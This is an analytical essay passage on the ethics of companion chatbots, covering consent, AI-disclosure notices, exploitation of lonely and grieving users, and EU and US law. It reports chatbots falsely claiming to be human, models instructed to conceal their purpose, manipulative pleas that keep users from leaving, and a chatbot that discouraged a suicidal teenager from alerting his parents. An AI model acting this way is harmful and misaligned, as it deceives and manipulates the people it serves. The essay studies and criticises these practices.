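People can have complete information and still misunderstand what they are consenting to. Psychiatrists use the term "therapeutic misconception" for the mistake research volunteers make when they assume that doctors chose their treatment to help them, although the trial's purpose is to gather data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* applies the term to users who overestimate how much therapeutic help a chatbot can give because it sounds empathetic. Words such as "compassionate"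 in an app's description may encourage the mistake. A user makes much the same mistake as the volunteers if she assumes that the chatbot's replies are for her benefit when the company selected them to bring her back.

Signing up is usually voluntary, though severe loneliness may make the choice less free. But users also decide during each conversation whether to keep talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. If a chatbot's manipulative plea gets a user to stay, the company therefore can't cite the user's decision as consent to the plea.

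The goodbye plea compromises a user's freedom to withdraw by pressuring them to stay, even though they can delete the app at any time. An ethics committee would object to the same kind of pressure in a drug trial. If a nurse wept and told a volunteer that she had nobody else whenever he tried to leave, the committee would object even though he could always walk out. The nine o'clock check-in, by contrast, meets all four conditions easily.

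### What an "I am an AI" notice changes

Several governments now require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but many people who grow attached to chatbots already know this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users gave their conversations emotional significance while knowing that the AI was artificial.

The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who think repeated reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder could also hurt an isolated person who has no other source of support. There is stronger evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is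 than that reminders harm them, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want more research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion that separated knowing that a chatbot is a machine from knowing what it is trying to do. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. The third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and how to persuade people, and told it to conceal that it was doing so.

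| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Label saying it was AI | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot either, while the instructions made them about 5 points colder towards it. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. It probably failed because it gave them no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI.

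Companies cannot assume that a similar notice would work on a companion app. A companion's influence builds up over months, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. The third group also learned several things at once, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which would put most people off. They still sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), perhaps because they were arguing back. So a notice could make users more sceptical of a companion without reducing the time they spend with it.

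Labels seem to matter more when people would otherwise believe they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people do an exercise designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Either a person or a language model wrote the replies, and the researchers varied which of the two they told participants it was. In deep conversations the AI created more closeness than the human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. These were first meetings, though, and the label no longer puts off someone who has talked to a Replika for two years.

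Presentation may influence people even when they know the facts. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a small study in which introducing a chatbot as human led people to reveal somewhat more about themselves, although they knew it was a machine. A company can therefore accurately label its companion as a chatbot and still get some of the effect of calling it human by giving it a surname and an invented childhood.

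### Chatbots that claim to be human

Some companion chatbots claim to be human despite being labelled as AI. In *The Ticker Tape*, Andelka Phillips prints the answers that several gave in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde said he was "quite human". A Kindroid companion claimed to be a time traveller who had been born human, and one on Nomi said, "I definitely think I'm human." On Nastia, one chatbot said it was "fully flesh and blood", while another admitted that it was not quite human. Pi, a conversational assistant, said it was an AI.

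Hardly anyone will believe a chatbot that claims to be Oscar Wilde. The Nastia chatbot's claim to be flesh and blood is more troubling, because it began with "To answer straight-up", which sounds like someone stepping out of a role to tell the truth. A handful of transcripts cannot show how often this happens.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) measured more systematically how often language models say they are AI when asked. They put twenty versions of the question to six models under different instructions. When the instructions asked only for a helpful assistant, most models nearly always said they were AI. When given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most said so less than half the time. When ordered never to admit it, every model told the truth less than 1.5% of the time, and adding an instruction to always disclose still left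 the rate below 25%. Newer models may do better, but Phillips's transcripts suggest that the problem persisted on companion apps in late 2026.

Gausen and colleagues propose a rule that lets chatbots role-play but requires them to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. A chatbot may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because software can play that role. Users can then enjoy the story without interruption and check whether they are talking to a human whenever they like. The rule helps only people who think to ask, and they learn only that they are talking to a machine.

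Yun and colleagues would extend the idea to the chatbot's behavior, suggesting that a companion should be able to explain, on request, what it remembers and where it is steering the conversation. When they showed users the hidden goals of their companion, Day, and the profiles it had built of them, some users felt empowered, but others were disenchanted.

A company might cite that disappointment as a reason to keep quiet. Learning how a conjuror does a trick can also be a letdown, and nobody thinks the audience's consent was invalid. But the audience knew there was a trick and chose not to look into it. Day's users could not have made that choice about its goals for their conversations, because they did not know it had any.

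### Agreeing to be moved or misled

People can agree to be moved or deceived without knowing the details in advance, and often the details would spoil the experience. Theatre audiences want the actors to make them cry, and poker players accept that their opponents will bluff. Their agreement has limits, though, and a poker player who accepts lies about the cards hasn't agreed to be lied to about whether the chips are worth any money.

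Sarah Buss extends the point from theatre and card games to romantic love. Someone hoping to win another person's love may hide a bad temper for a few weeks or pretend to be less keen than they are. Buss thinks love often involves much of this behaviour and may even require it, so an autonomous person would not always reject being manipulated. A company selling companion chatbots could similarly argue that a user who wants a romance presumably wants some of what comes with one, including an occasional "don't go yet".

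Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, agree with Buss that seduction can be welcome, and they think it needs the complicity of the person seduced. But they deny that autonomy survives every deception. Like Buss, they discuss Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes pretends to love Cordelia until she falls in love with him, then abandons her. Buss's argument, as they reconstruct it, is that people act autonomously when they make the choice they see as justified, and that deceived people can still do this, as Cordelia did.

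Martin and Strudler compare Cordelia with Columbus, who sailed west thinking that he might reach India. He was mistaken, but he knew that he might be, so the gamble was his own. They argue that a mistake undermines autonomy when it is deep, is not the person's fault and is not part of a reasonable gamble. Love is usually a gamble too, but Cordelia's case is different because she thinks they both want love, while Johannes wants only a single night. She also trusts him to tell the truth about himself, which gives him some control over her decision.

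A user who knows that her companion is software is better informed than Cordelia, since she does not expect it to love her. But she can still be mistaken about the purpose of the conversation. She may treat it as a story for her enjoyment, while the company uses it to test which lines make people stay. Courtship also carries risks for both people. A suitor who plays hard to get may lose the other person, or fall in love and suffer for it. The company runs no such risk, and it can try a line on a million people and keep it if it works. Buss's argument is a good defence of a flirtatious companion, but a much weaker defence of a plea to stay that a company keeps because it lengthens sessions.

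Some deception wrongs nobody. In another of Martin and Strudler's examples, you invent a story to get a friend to the airport, where he is delighted to find his wife just back from military service. One plausible explanation for why the lie doesn't wrong him is that he approves of it as soon as he knows everything. A surprise twist in a role-play would pass that test, but few users would approve if they learned why their companion had begged them to stay.

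Users who agree to a story with a chatbot do not normally agree to be pressured about when to stop. People who buy a theatre ticket have hardly agreed to let an actor beg them to stay so that the theatre can sell more drinks. But some users want that pressure. Ayrin asked ChatGPT to play a possessive boyfriend, and a cheerful goodnight would spoil the fiction.

People who practise bondage agree that "no" can be part of the scene and choose a separate safe word that ends it. A companion app could likewise let users choose a phrase or press a button to make the character drop the act and say goodnight. Gausen and colleagues reject a universal safe word for making an AI admit what it is, because many users would not know it and fraudsters could train their systems to ignore it. Neither objection applies to a word that a user picks for her own companion. With such a word in place, she can consent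 even to a bedtime plea, but only if she asked for it. If the plea came with the app, her enjoyment of role-play is not enough to count as consent.

### When leaving becomes expensive

Most people sign up before they have formed any attachment to the chatbot. The Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy* notes that many heavy users of Replika and Character.AI began by experimenting for fun and were slowly captivated. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot over just four weeks.

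This changes what staying can tell us about consent. Let b be what the app is worth to a user over the coming months, and c what leaving would cost her in grief and lost history. She will stay if

b + c > 0

On the first day, a user would lose almost nothing by leaving, so staying suggests that the app is worth something to her. After two years she may have much more to lose, and she may stay even if the app now does her more harm than good. The company could also make the product worse or raise the price, and she would stay as long as leaving seemed worse. Leaving a spouse or an old friend is hard too, but the spouse or friend usually also has something to lose.

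A company can change the terms quickly, as Replika's users found out in February 2023. About half of them were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and erotic role-play was a paid feature. After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, the company tightened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. Users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that the change made users feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who felt this way tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

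Removing the feature was not manipulation, because it tricked nobody, and keeping sexual material away from children is a good reason to act. But the removal is a problem for the consent defence, because subscribers had agreed to one relationship and then had to choose between a different one and none. They had probably accepted terms of service that allowed changes, but before they had anything to lose. Greenspan traces the wrong of manipulation to unfair terms of social exchange, but a companion app's terms can be unfair without manipulation if one side can rewrite them at will and only the other loses by leaving. When Replika restored the feature for existing users, it in effect went back to the terms they had accepted.

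The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, which Syracuse University says affected thousands of people. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users had a week left to talk to their companions, while Scientific American says that some realised the app was closing only a few days before. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, surveyed 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Many worked with their companion to decide what to do, and most coped by saving its personality so that they could recreate it on another platform. People who answer such a survey are probably more attached than the average user, but they are also the ones for whom c is highest.

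More notice helps, though it does not remove the loss. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba shut down Qwen's companion feature on 15 July 2026, the day new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to a sister app, though some doubted that the characters would be the same there. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users about two weeks' notice before the model's final retirement from ChatGPT. A company may go bankrupt, or a government may leave it little choice but to end a service, so it cannot promise users that a companion will last. It can tell them so at the start, before they become attached.

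### Four remedies compared

Notices, opt-in features, periodic renewal and easy exit each repair a different part of consent.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | The false belief that a person is writing | Attachment among people who already know |
| Notice of how the company selects replies | Ignorance of what the company is after | Pressure that works even on people who see through it |
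| Opt-in emotional features | Features that nobody asked for | Choices made before the user knows what attachment is like |
| Periodic renewal | Consent that has gone out of date | A "yes" from habit or fear of loss |
| Easy exit | Pressure and penalties on leaving | Grief, and hooks earlier in the conversation |

A notice about how the company selects replies is more useful than another reminder that the chatbot is an AI, but its usefulness depends on the company's honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Notices also leave users to read the text and then resist the design themselves.

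An opt-in suits unprompted messages and a chatbot's claims that it needs the user. Someone who switches on "let my companion miss me" has at least agreed to that specific behavior, but she agreed on her first day, when she couldn't know how she would feel about it in a year.

Renewal addresses that problem by repeating the question, perhaps twice a year, and turning off any feature she does not confirm. The question should be rare, because people click through frequent questions without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. Saying no should also be easy. If she must accept everything or lose the companion, her answer will mostly reflect her wish to keep it. If she can stop the "I miss you" messages and keep the companion, her answer will better reflect what she wants.

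Letting users leave easily does the most to address chatbots' pleas for them to stay, and it requires the least of users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion apps, recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. Users who are leaving for good need more help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found more than 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships on five Reddit forums, and argues that companies should help people end these relationships on their own terms. For some users that would mean a last conversation, and for others a file of everything they and the companion had written. Soulmate's users had only a few days to rescue their companions' personalities themselves. A download button would have spared them that work, though it would not have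 restored the companions they knew.

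## Vulnerability, and when meeting a need exploits it

A chatbot that lets people leave easily helps some users more than others. One user may have a husband in the next room, while another will not speak to anybody until the shops open in the morning. People with nobody else to talk to may benefit most from a companion app, but a company that behaves badly can also harm them the most. Whether the app helps or exploits them depends partly on what makes them vulnerable.

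### Three sources of vulnerability

A vulnerable person runs a higher risk of harm than most people, or is less able to avoid it. Ethics committees have often dealt with this by listing groups. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American principles for research on human beings, named racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, warn that such labels encourage stereotypes and unwanted protection. But if everyone counts as vulnerable, the word no longer helps anyone decide who needs what. They suggest asking where the vulnerability comes from, and they distinguish three sources, which can overlap:

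- Inherent vulnerability comes from being human. Everyone has a body that can fail and needs other people, though age, health and disability affect how much.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flooded home may be a few bad weeks for an insured family in a rich country and a lasting catastrophe for a family in a poor one.
- Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions or help that backfires. Someone with a cognitive disability needs a carer, for example, and the carer may turn out to be an abuser.

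The table applies these to three imaginary users.

| User | Inherent | Situational | Pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved man | Grief, because people need those they love | An empty house, and friends who stopped calling a month after the funeral | His companion says it will be lonely if he accepts a dinner invitation |
| Isolated girl of 15 | A strong wish for approval and little practice at resisting impulses | A new school where she knows nobody | Her companion says her classmates would never understand her |
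| Man in acute distress | Panic, which makes it hard to think beyond the next hour | It is three in the morning and the clinic opens at nine | The chatbot agrees that everyone has given up on him |

The company is responsible for what its chatbot says about the dinner invitation, even though it did not cause the bereavement or the move to a new school. *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions* (Baggot, 2025) describes a real case similar to the last column. Adam Raine, a teenager, began by using ChatGPT for homework and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. He was already in danger when he suggested leaving a sign of his intentions where his parents would see it, and the chatbot discouraged him, which made it harder for anyone else to help him.

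Rogers and her co-authors think that pathogenic vulnerability typically leaves people feeling more powerless, and that a good response gives them back some control. For the bereaved man, that might mean a companion that asks what he would like to bring to the dinner. Taking the app away would leave him with even less say over his evenings.

### What a company owes to people who depend on it

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that vulnerability creates duties. As Rogers and colleagues explain his view, people are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in some particular respect. For example, a patient is vulnerable to her own surgeon's mistakes but not to those of a surgeon in another city. He held that we must protect the interests of people who are especially vulnerable to what we do, and that the more we can affect those interests, the greater our duty. We can have such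 duties without agreeing to them, since many duties, in Goodin's words, are "things that just happen to you".

This matters most for general-purpose assistants. On Goodin's principle, OpenAI owes something to people who confide in ChatGPT, because its decisions can upset their lives, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o did. That holds even if OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a tool for many tasks and never offered it as a confidant.

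Goodin also thought it didn't matter how the dependence came about. Eva Kittay objects that the history often matters, and Rogers and her co-authors agree. A man who becomes infatuated with a barista is vulnerable to her, but she owes him little beyond ordinary courtesy. A company that sends its users "I miss you" messages is in a different position, because it has encouraged the attachment and makes money from it. Kittay's objection is a reason to expect less of a company that did nothing to encourage the attachment, though perhaps still something.

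Goodin thinks exploitation is easiest when one side controls something that the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. Many companies offer chatbots, and the experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that some attachment transfers to a new one, but only one company can supply a particular companion with two years of the user's history. Each company therefore has something like a monopoly over its most attached users.

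### An exchange that helps both sides can still be unfair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Using a weakness is not enough, since a chess player who attacks a badly defended king does nothing wrong. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, pointed out that some exploitation benefits both sides. If a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is better off for buying it, but the seller has still exploited her because she does worse than she would in a fair deal.

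A defender of companion apps therefore cannot rule out exploitation by showing that the app relieves loneliness. Suppose that a widow would pay up to $60 a month for her companion, and that a fair price is $15. The company works out from her messages that she is newly bereaved and charges her $45. Measured in dollars:

gain from the actual deal = 60 − 45 = 15

gain from a fair deal = 60 − 15 = 45

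The app leaves her $15 better off than she would be without it, but $30 worse off than she should be. The company may point to the $15 gain, but the hiker also benefits from paying $1,000, since it saves her life.

Whether a sale is exploitative depends on what counts as a fair price. Wertheimer defines it as the price in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or special need. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought a merchant may charge the going rate for an anchor, but if that is £100, he may not demand £5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress.

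By this standard, a company that charges everyone $15 doesn't exploit anyone through its price, even though its lonely customers need the product more. The encyclopedia also cites Matt Zwolinski's example of a builder who charges the normal rate to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the owner's bad luck without exploiting her.

But the price is only one of the terms. Users also give a companion app their time, secrets and trust, and a fairly priced subscription can still come with unfair pressure. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had to pay for extra messages to make up with an AI boyfriend after quarrels had used up her free ones. The product charged her to relieve distress it had caused, rather than to meet a need she already had.

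Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue for a different standard, under which a person exploits others by profiting from dealings with them without making sure their basic needs are met. If companionship is a basic need, this is a serious challenge to an app that comforts a man every evening and leaves him just as lonely the next day. The standard is hard to apply, though. In the encyclopedia's example, it is unclear how much a customer would have to pay for one apple to meet the stallholder's needs. It is just as unclear how much a company must do for the social life of a customer who pays $15 a month. The complaint is stronger against a company that sees a customer beginning to make friends and tries to hold on to him.

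Benjamin Ferguson thinks that unfairness alone does not make someone an exploiter, because many ordinary transactions are slightly unfair without anyone knowing whom they favour. The exploiter must also believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. A company that has read its own data on pleas to departing users would probably meet that condition. Ferguson's more recent *Exploitation’s Grounding Problem* challenges the common view that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong, so that question remains unsettled. On the encyclopedia's account, someone who gains from a victim can still be an exploiter even if unforeseen costs leave them worse off overall.

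### "They would have nobody without us"

A company has no duty to offer a companion app. If it offers one on unfair terms and lonely people are still better off, it seems odd to say that it behaves worse than a company that does nothing for them. Philosophers call the view that it behaves no worse the "non-worseness claim", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt it. Even those who accept it could conclude that doing nothing for people in need is worse than we thought, rather than that exploitation is better.

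The claim also gives chatbot companies a weaker defense than it seems to. It covers only deals that benefit both sides and to which both consent, and it compares the deal with no deal. The relevant comparison for the goodbye plea is the same app without it, since critics of the plea aren't asking for the app to disappear. Flourish shows that a company can provide such an app.

Allen Wood warns, more persuasively, that banning exploitation can leave a vulnerable person even worse off, because a ban does nothing about the need that made the exploitation possible. Closing a companion app would not bring back the bereaved man's friends. That is a good reason to regulate the terms on which companies sell companionship before forbidding them to sell it.

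### A therapist also invites reliance

Few people would say that a therapist exploits a depressed client by charging the usual fee, although the therapist earns a living from clients' distress and asks them to come back every week. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) observes that both therapy and fraud depend on trust, and that trusting someone is different from their deserving it. Krook worries most about chatbots when the user wants emotional support and the company wants profit. Therapists also want to be paid, but they deserve trust largely because their profession limits how they may earn their fees.

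Therapists must put their clients' interests first during treatment and may not use what they learn for their own ends. Wertheimer's book treats sexual exploitation in psychotherapy as one of its main cases, according to the description on Hoopla. Even if a client agrees to an affair with the therapist and enjoys it, the therapist is still abusing a position of trust.

Therapists also work towards the client's independence. The timetable helps, since a session usually ends after an hour and the client has to manage without the therapist for the rest of the week, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour. A good therapist prepares the client for the end of treatment and suggests somebody else if the client still needs help.

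A company could not take on all these duties. Complete loyalty would mean advising users to cancel whenever the money would do them more good elsewhere, and we do not expect that of a cinema or a gym. But a company can accept a narrower duty and promise never to keep users talking or sell them things by using what they confide. The widow's $45 subscription would break that promise, and so would a chatbot that had learned to mention her late husband whenever she was about to log off.

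Whether a company has a duty to build users' independence should depend on what it sells. A company that offers a therapy app should accept this duty, because therapy is partly meant to reduce the client's need for treatment. Baggot notes that some chatbots have falsely claimed to be licensed therapists, and it is fair to hold a company whose product does that to a therapist's standards. But we don't expect friends to prepare each other to stop needing the friendship, and a housebound woman of 80 may reasonably want to keep her chatbot companion for the rest of her life.

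*Processed Empathy*, by O'Driscoll and Dechant, proposes that companies measure success by how much users engage with other people in real life. That would be a better target than minutes in the app, but it would count the housebound woman as a failure, however happy she was. For products sold as friends, it seems fairer to require only that the companion not object when users want to go out.

The duty to end the relationship properly is the easiest to transfer, since any company can give notice and let users take their history with them. The main obstacle is bankruptcy. A therapist who retires can hand clients over to a colleague, but a company that has run out of money may not be able to afford to keep its servers running for another month. Companies that sell long-term companionship could set aside enough money for a closing period while they are still solvent.

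### Whether a lonely person can consent

Need does not by itself make consent invalid. A hungry person can still consent to buy bread, and a lonely person can still consent to join a choir, get married or subscribe to a companion app. If need ruled out consent, hardly anyone could consent to the things that matter most to them. Still, Thomas Aquinas had reason to worry, in the thirteenth century, that people who borrow money out of necessity do not do so quite voluntarily.

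Treating lonely people as unable to consent could also harm them. Rogers and colleagues describe how research ethics once reduced vulnerability to whether a person could consent, and how committees then excluded pregnant women, children, old people and people with mental illnesses from studies, so doctors knew less about which treatments worked for those patients. A rule that kept lonely adults off companion apps would similarly exclude the people the apps might help most.

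The bereaved man can still consent despite his loneliness, but the company has a greater obligation to be careful about what it asks of him, because he will find it harder to refuse. Offering him an annual subscription a week after the funeral may be legal and still take unfair advantage of him, whereas a monthly plan that he can cancel would give him the same comfort.

Acute distress is different, because panic or despair can temporarily take away a person's ability to weigh a decision. A company should not treat anything a man agrees to in that condition as final, whether it is a purchase or a new setting that lets his companion plead with him. He still needs a response, so the chatbot should stop selling but keep answering and help him reach a person. The 15-year-old can agree to some things and not others, and most legal systems already treat minors' consent as limited.

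### The charge of condescension

Describing users as vulnerable may sound patronising. The New York Review of Books notes that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller expected a similar complaint about their book *Phishing for Phools*, that its picture of human beings was inaccurate and condescending. The book argues, in Prospect's summary, that firms can often do better by exploiting people's weaknesses than by helping them act in their own interests. A "phool" is a person led astray by false information, emotion or a bias in thinking. Akerlof and Shiller replied to the complaint that people make a great many bad decisions, with results that nobody could want.

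The Claremont Review of Books describes the more traditional view that consumers know what they are buying and buy only what they expect to be worth the cost. On this view, interfering with their purchases makes them less free and worse off.

Akerlof and Shiller's reply is not good enough for companion apps. Someone who loses his savings in a fraud will agree that he made a mistake, but a widower who talks to a Replika every night may have thought about it carefully and decided that it suits him. Telling him he was tricked would be insulting and quite possibly false. Protecting people can also harm them. Rogers and her co-authors argue that the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities, ostensibly to protect children from abuse, treated those communities as incompetent and created new vulnerabilities.

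A better answer is to separate limits on users from limits on companies. A rule that locked adults out of their companion after an hour, or made them get a doctor's note, would override their choices. A rule that a chatbot must accept a goodbye would not, since anyone who wants to continue can keep typing. It protects the choice of a user who has already decided to go to bed. We can support such a rule without thinking users are fools, just as we forbid shops to use false weights without thinking their customers can't do arithmetic.

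Limits on companies and limits on users can be hard to separate, because a rule about a product can remove something its users want. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its software, subscribers lost a relationship they had chosen. A law against warm chatbots would bind only companies, but it would leave millions of adults with a colder product than they want. To see whether a limit on companies also limits users, we can ask what an informed adult loses by it. If some people want a feature once they know what it is for, the company should be able to offer it to them as a choice. Warmth and a possessive vampire character both pass that test, but a price that goes up when the customer is grieving does not.

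The traditional view also gives no reason to oppose such rules, because it assumes that consumers know what they are buying. Few users of companion apps know how the company selects the chatbot's replies.

Rogers and her co-authors also cite John O'Neill's point that depending on others is less humiliating when everyone recognises that they are vulnerable too. A rule that applies to every user fits this point well, because nobody has to say they are lonely to benefit from it.

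### Who is most susceptible

Most writers on the subject name the same groups as vulnerable. Baggot lists adolescents, the socially isolated, the bereaved and the elderly, and thinks people without reliable human ties are most at risk of unhealthy reliance. O'Driscoll and Dechant name children, lonely people and people in a mental health crisis. They also describe how isolation might turn into dependency. Talking to a chatbot relieves anxiety because it is always kind and available. Human company then seems harder by comparison, so the person avoids it and comes to need the chatbot more. This is plausible, but neither paper measures how often it happens.

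When Suh and colleagues followed people for a year, loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use, but using AI to escape from problems did. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues with ordinary British adults, emotional conversations with a warm chatbot raised the share of people who wanted it more and liked it less. The most effective reply to a goodbye worked on people who had met the chatbot only five minutes earlier. Curiosity and good manners themselves make people vulnerable, so a hook can work on someone who is neither lonely nor bereaved.

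These studies suggest that a person's reasons for opening the app may be a better guide to risk than age or marital status. They do not show that lonely or grieving people are safe, because small samples of volunteers contain few people in a crisis.

### What a company can learn from conversations

Companies can observe those reasons in ways researchers seldom can. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities that come from belonging to a disadvantaged group from those that come from a person's own history and habits. A billboard can exploit only weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, while a digital platform can find an individual's weaknesses and choose when to exploit them. *Online Manipulation* describes a 2017 Australian newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document. The newspaper said Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious"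 or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not offer tools to target advertisements based on people's emotional state.

Facebook would have had to infer those moods from posts and pictures, but people tell a chatbot directly that they cannot sleep or that their mother has died. Krook writes that language models can recognise a user's emotional state during a conversation and mirror it. OpenAI evidently detects something similar, since ChatGPT can switch models when a conversation becomes emotional and the company keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a small model learned to use background descriptions to identify the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement.

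Recognising a sad conversation is easier than knowing that a particular person is in danger, however. Suppose that 200 of an app's 10,000 users are in acute distress. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else:

correct flags = 0.90 × 200 = 180

false flags = 0.03 × 9,800 = 294

share of flags that are correct = 180 ÷ (180 + 294) ≈ 38%

Even this fairly accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Locking all of them out would cut off 294 people by mistake, but those 294 would lose almost nothing if the company instead stopped trying to sell things to everyone flagged and mentioned that they could talk to a person. A company should respond more gently when it is less certain about a user's condition.

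A company could also use the same detector to choose which users to charge $45. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that chatbot companies deliberately target people at vulnerable moments, but a company that builds such a tool will find it harder to claim it didn't know a user was vulnerable. Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, a thesis on online advertising, defines manipulation partly by the influencer's awareness that a method is likely to exploit the target's weaknesses. A company that flags a user as distressed and still lets its chatbot beg him to stay has that awareness.

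Detection also requires software to examine very private conversations, and some users would object to that even when it is for their protection. The intrusion is probably worth it for a crisis. But the company can remove the goodbye plea for all 10,000 users without a detector, and that would include the 20 distressed people the detector missed.

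## Where laws, courts and companies draw the line

Few laws clearly require a company to remove the goodbye plea, though it could do so for all its users tomorrow. Lawmakers have mostly worried about chatbots that pass for human, endanger children or respond badly to people who are suicidal. Some rules do cover the five design features, but how far depends on whether those rules are based on deception, pressure, harm, consent or vulnerability.

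### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
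3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A user who says she is going to bed but stays because the chatbot pleads with her has made a decision she would not otherwise have made. It is less clear that the plea impaired her ability to make an informed decision, since she still knows what time it is and when her shift starts. The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. Losing half an hour of sleep once is hardly significant, though losing it every night adds up to more than 180 hours a year.

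The European Commission's guidelines accept that harm can build up in this way and leave the assessment to individual cases. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, think the Act still fits companion apps badly. In their view, law works well for "one-shot" harms with a clear threshold and a traceable cause, but dependence develops slowly and differs from person to person. They also object that the ban concentrates on decisions and neglects emotional bonds. For example, someone who has talked to a Replika every night for two years may be unable to name any decision it distorted.

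The word "purposefully" is another difficulty, because the first condition seems to require that a manipulative technique be used on purpose, even though the second covers unintended effects. A company whose chatbot learned its pleas from training on user approval would surely cite that word in its defence.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It protects an isolated girl of 15 more clearly than a bereaved man, because grief is not on the list. A court would have to decide whether living alone after a death counts as a specific social situation. Teo and colleagues add that lawmakers who use such categories assume they can identify vulnerable people in advance, whereas a companion app may make someone vulnerable over months of use.

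### Deception and unfairness in American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

This makes the chatbot's claim to need the user the easiest of the five features to challenge. Most adults know that software does not get lonely, but the FTC could ask how a lonely person who signed up looking for affection would take the claim. The company's advertising would count too. Teo and colleagues point out that Replika has promised "an AI friend that really cares".

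Unfairness does not require a false statement. It has three conditions:

- The practice causes substantial injury, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Both sides in a dispute over the goodbye plea could cite the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. It says that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In the goodbye experiments, a plea kept people for an extra 26 seconds, so an app that used one in a million goodbyes a day would take up about 7,200 hours of its users' time. But the statement also says that emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and a company would argue that anyone can avoid the plea by closing the app.

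The FTC has acted against manipulative design before. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident. Financial losses like these are easier to prove than harms such as lost sleep. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from engagement, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

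### Laws written for companion apps

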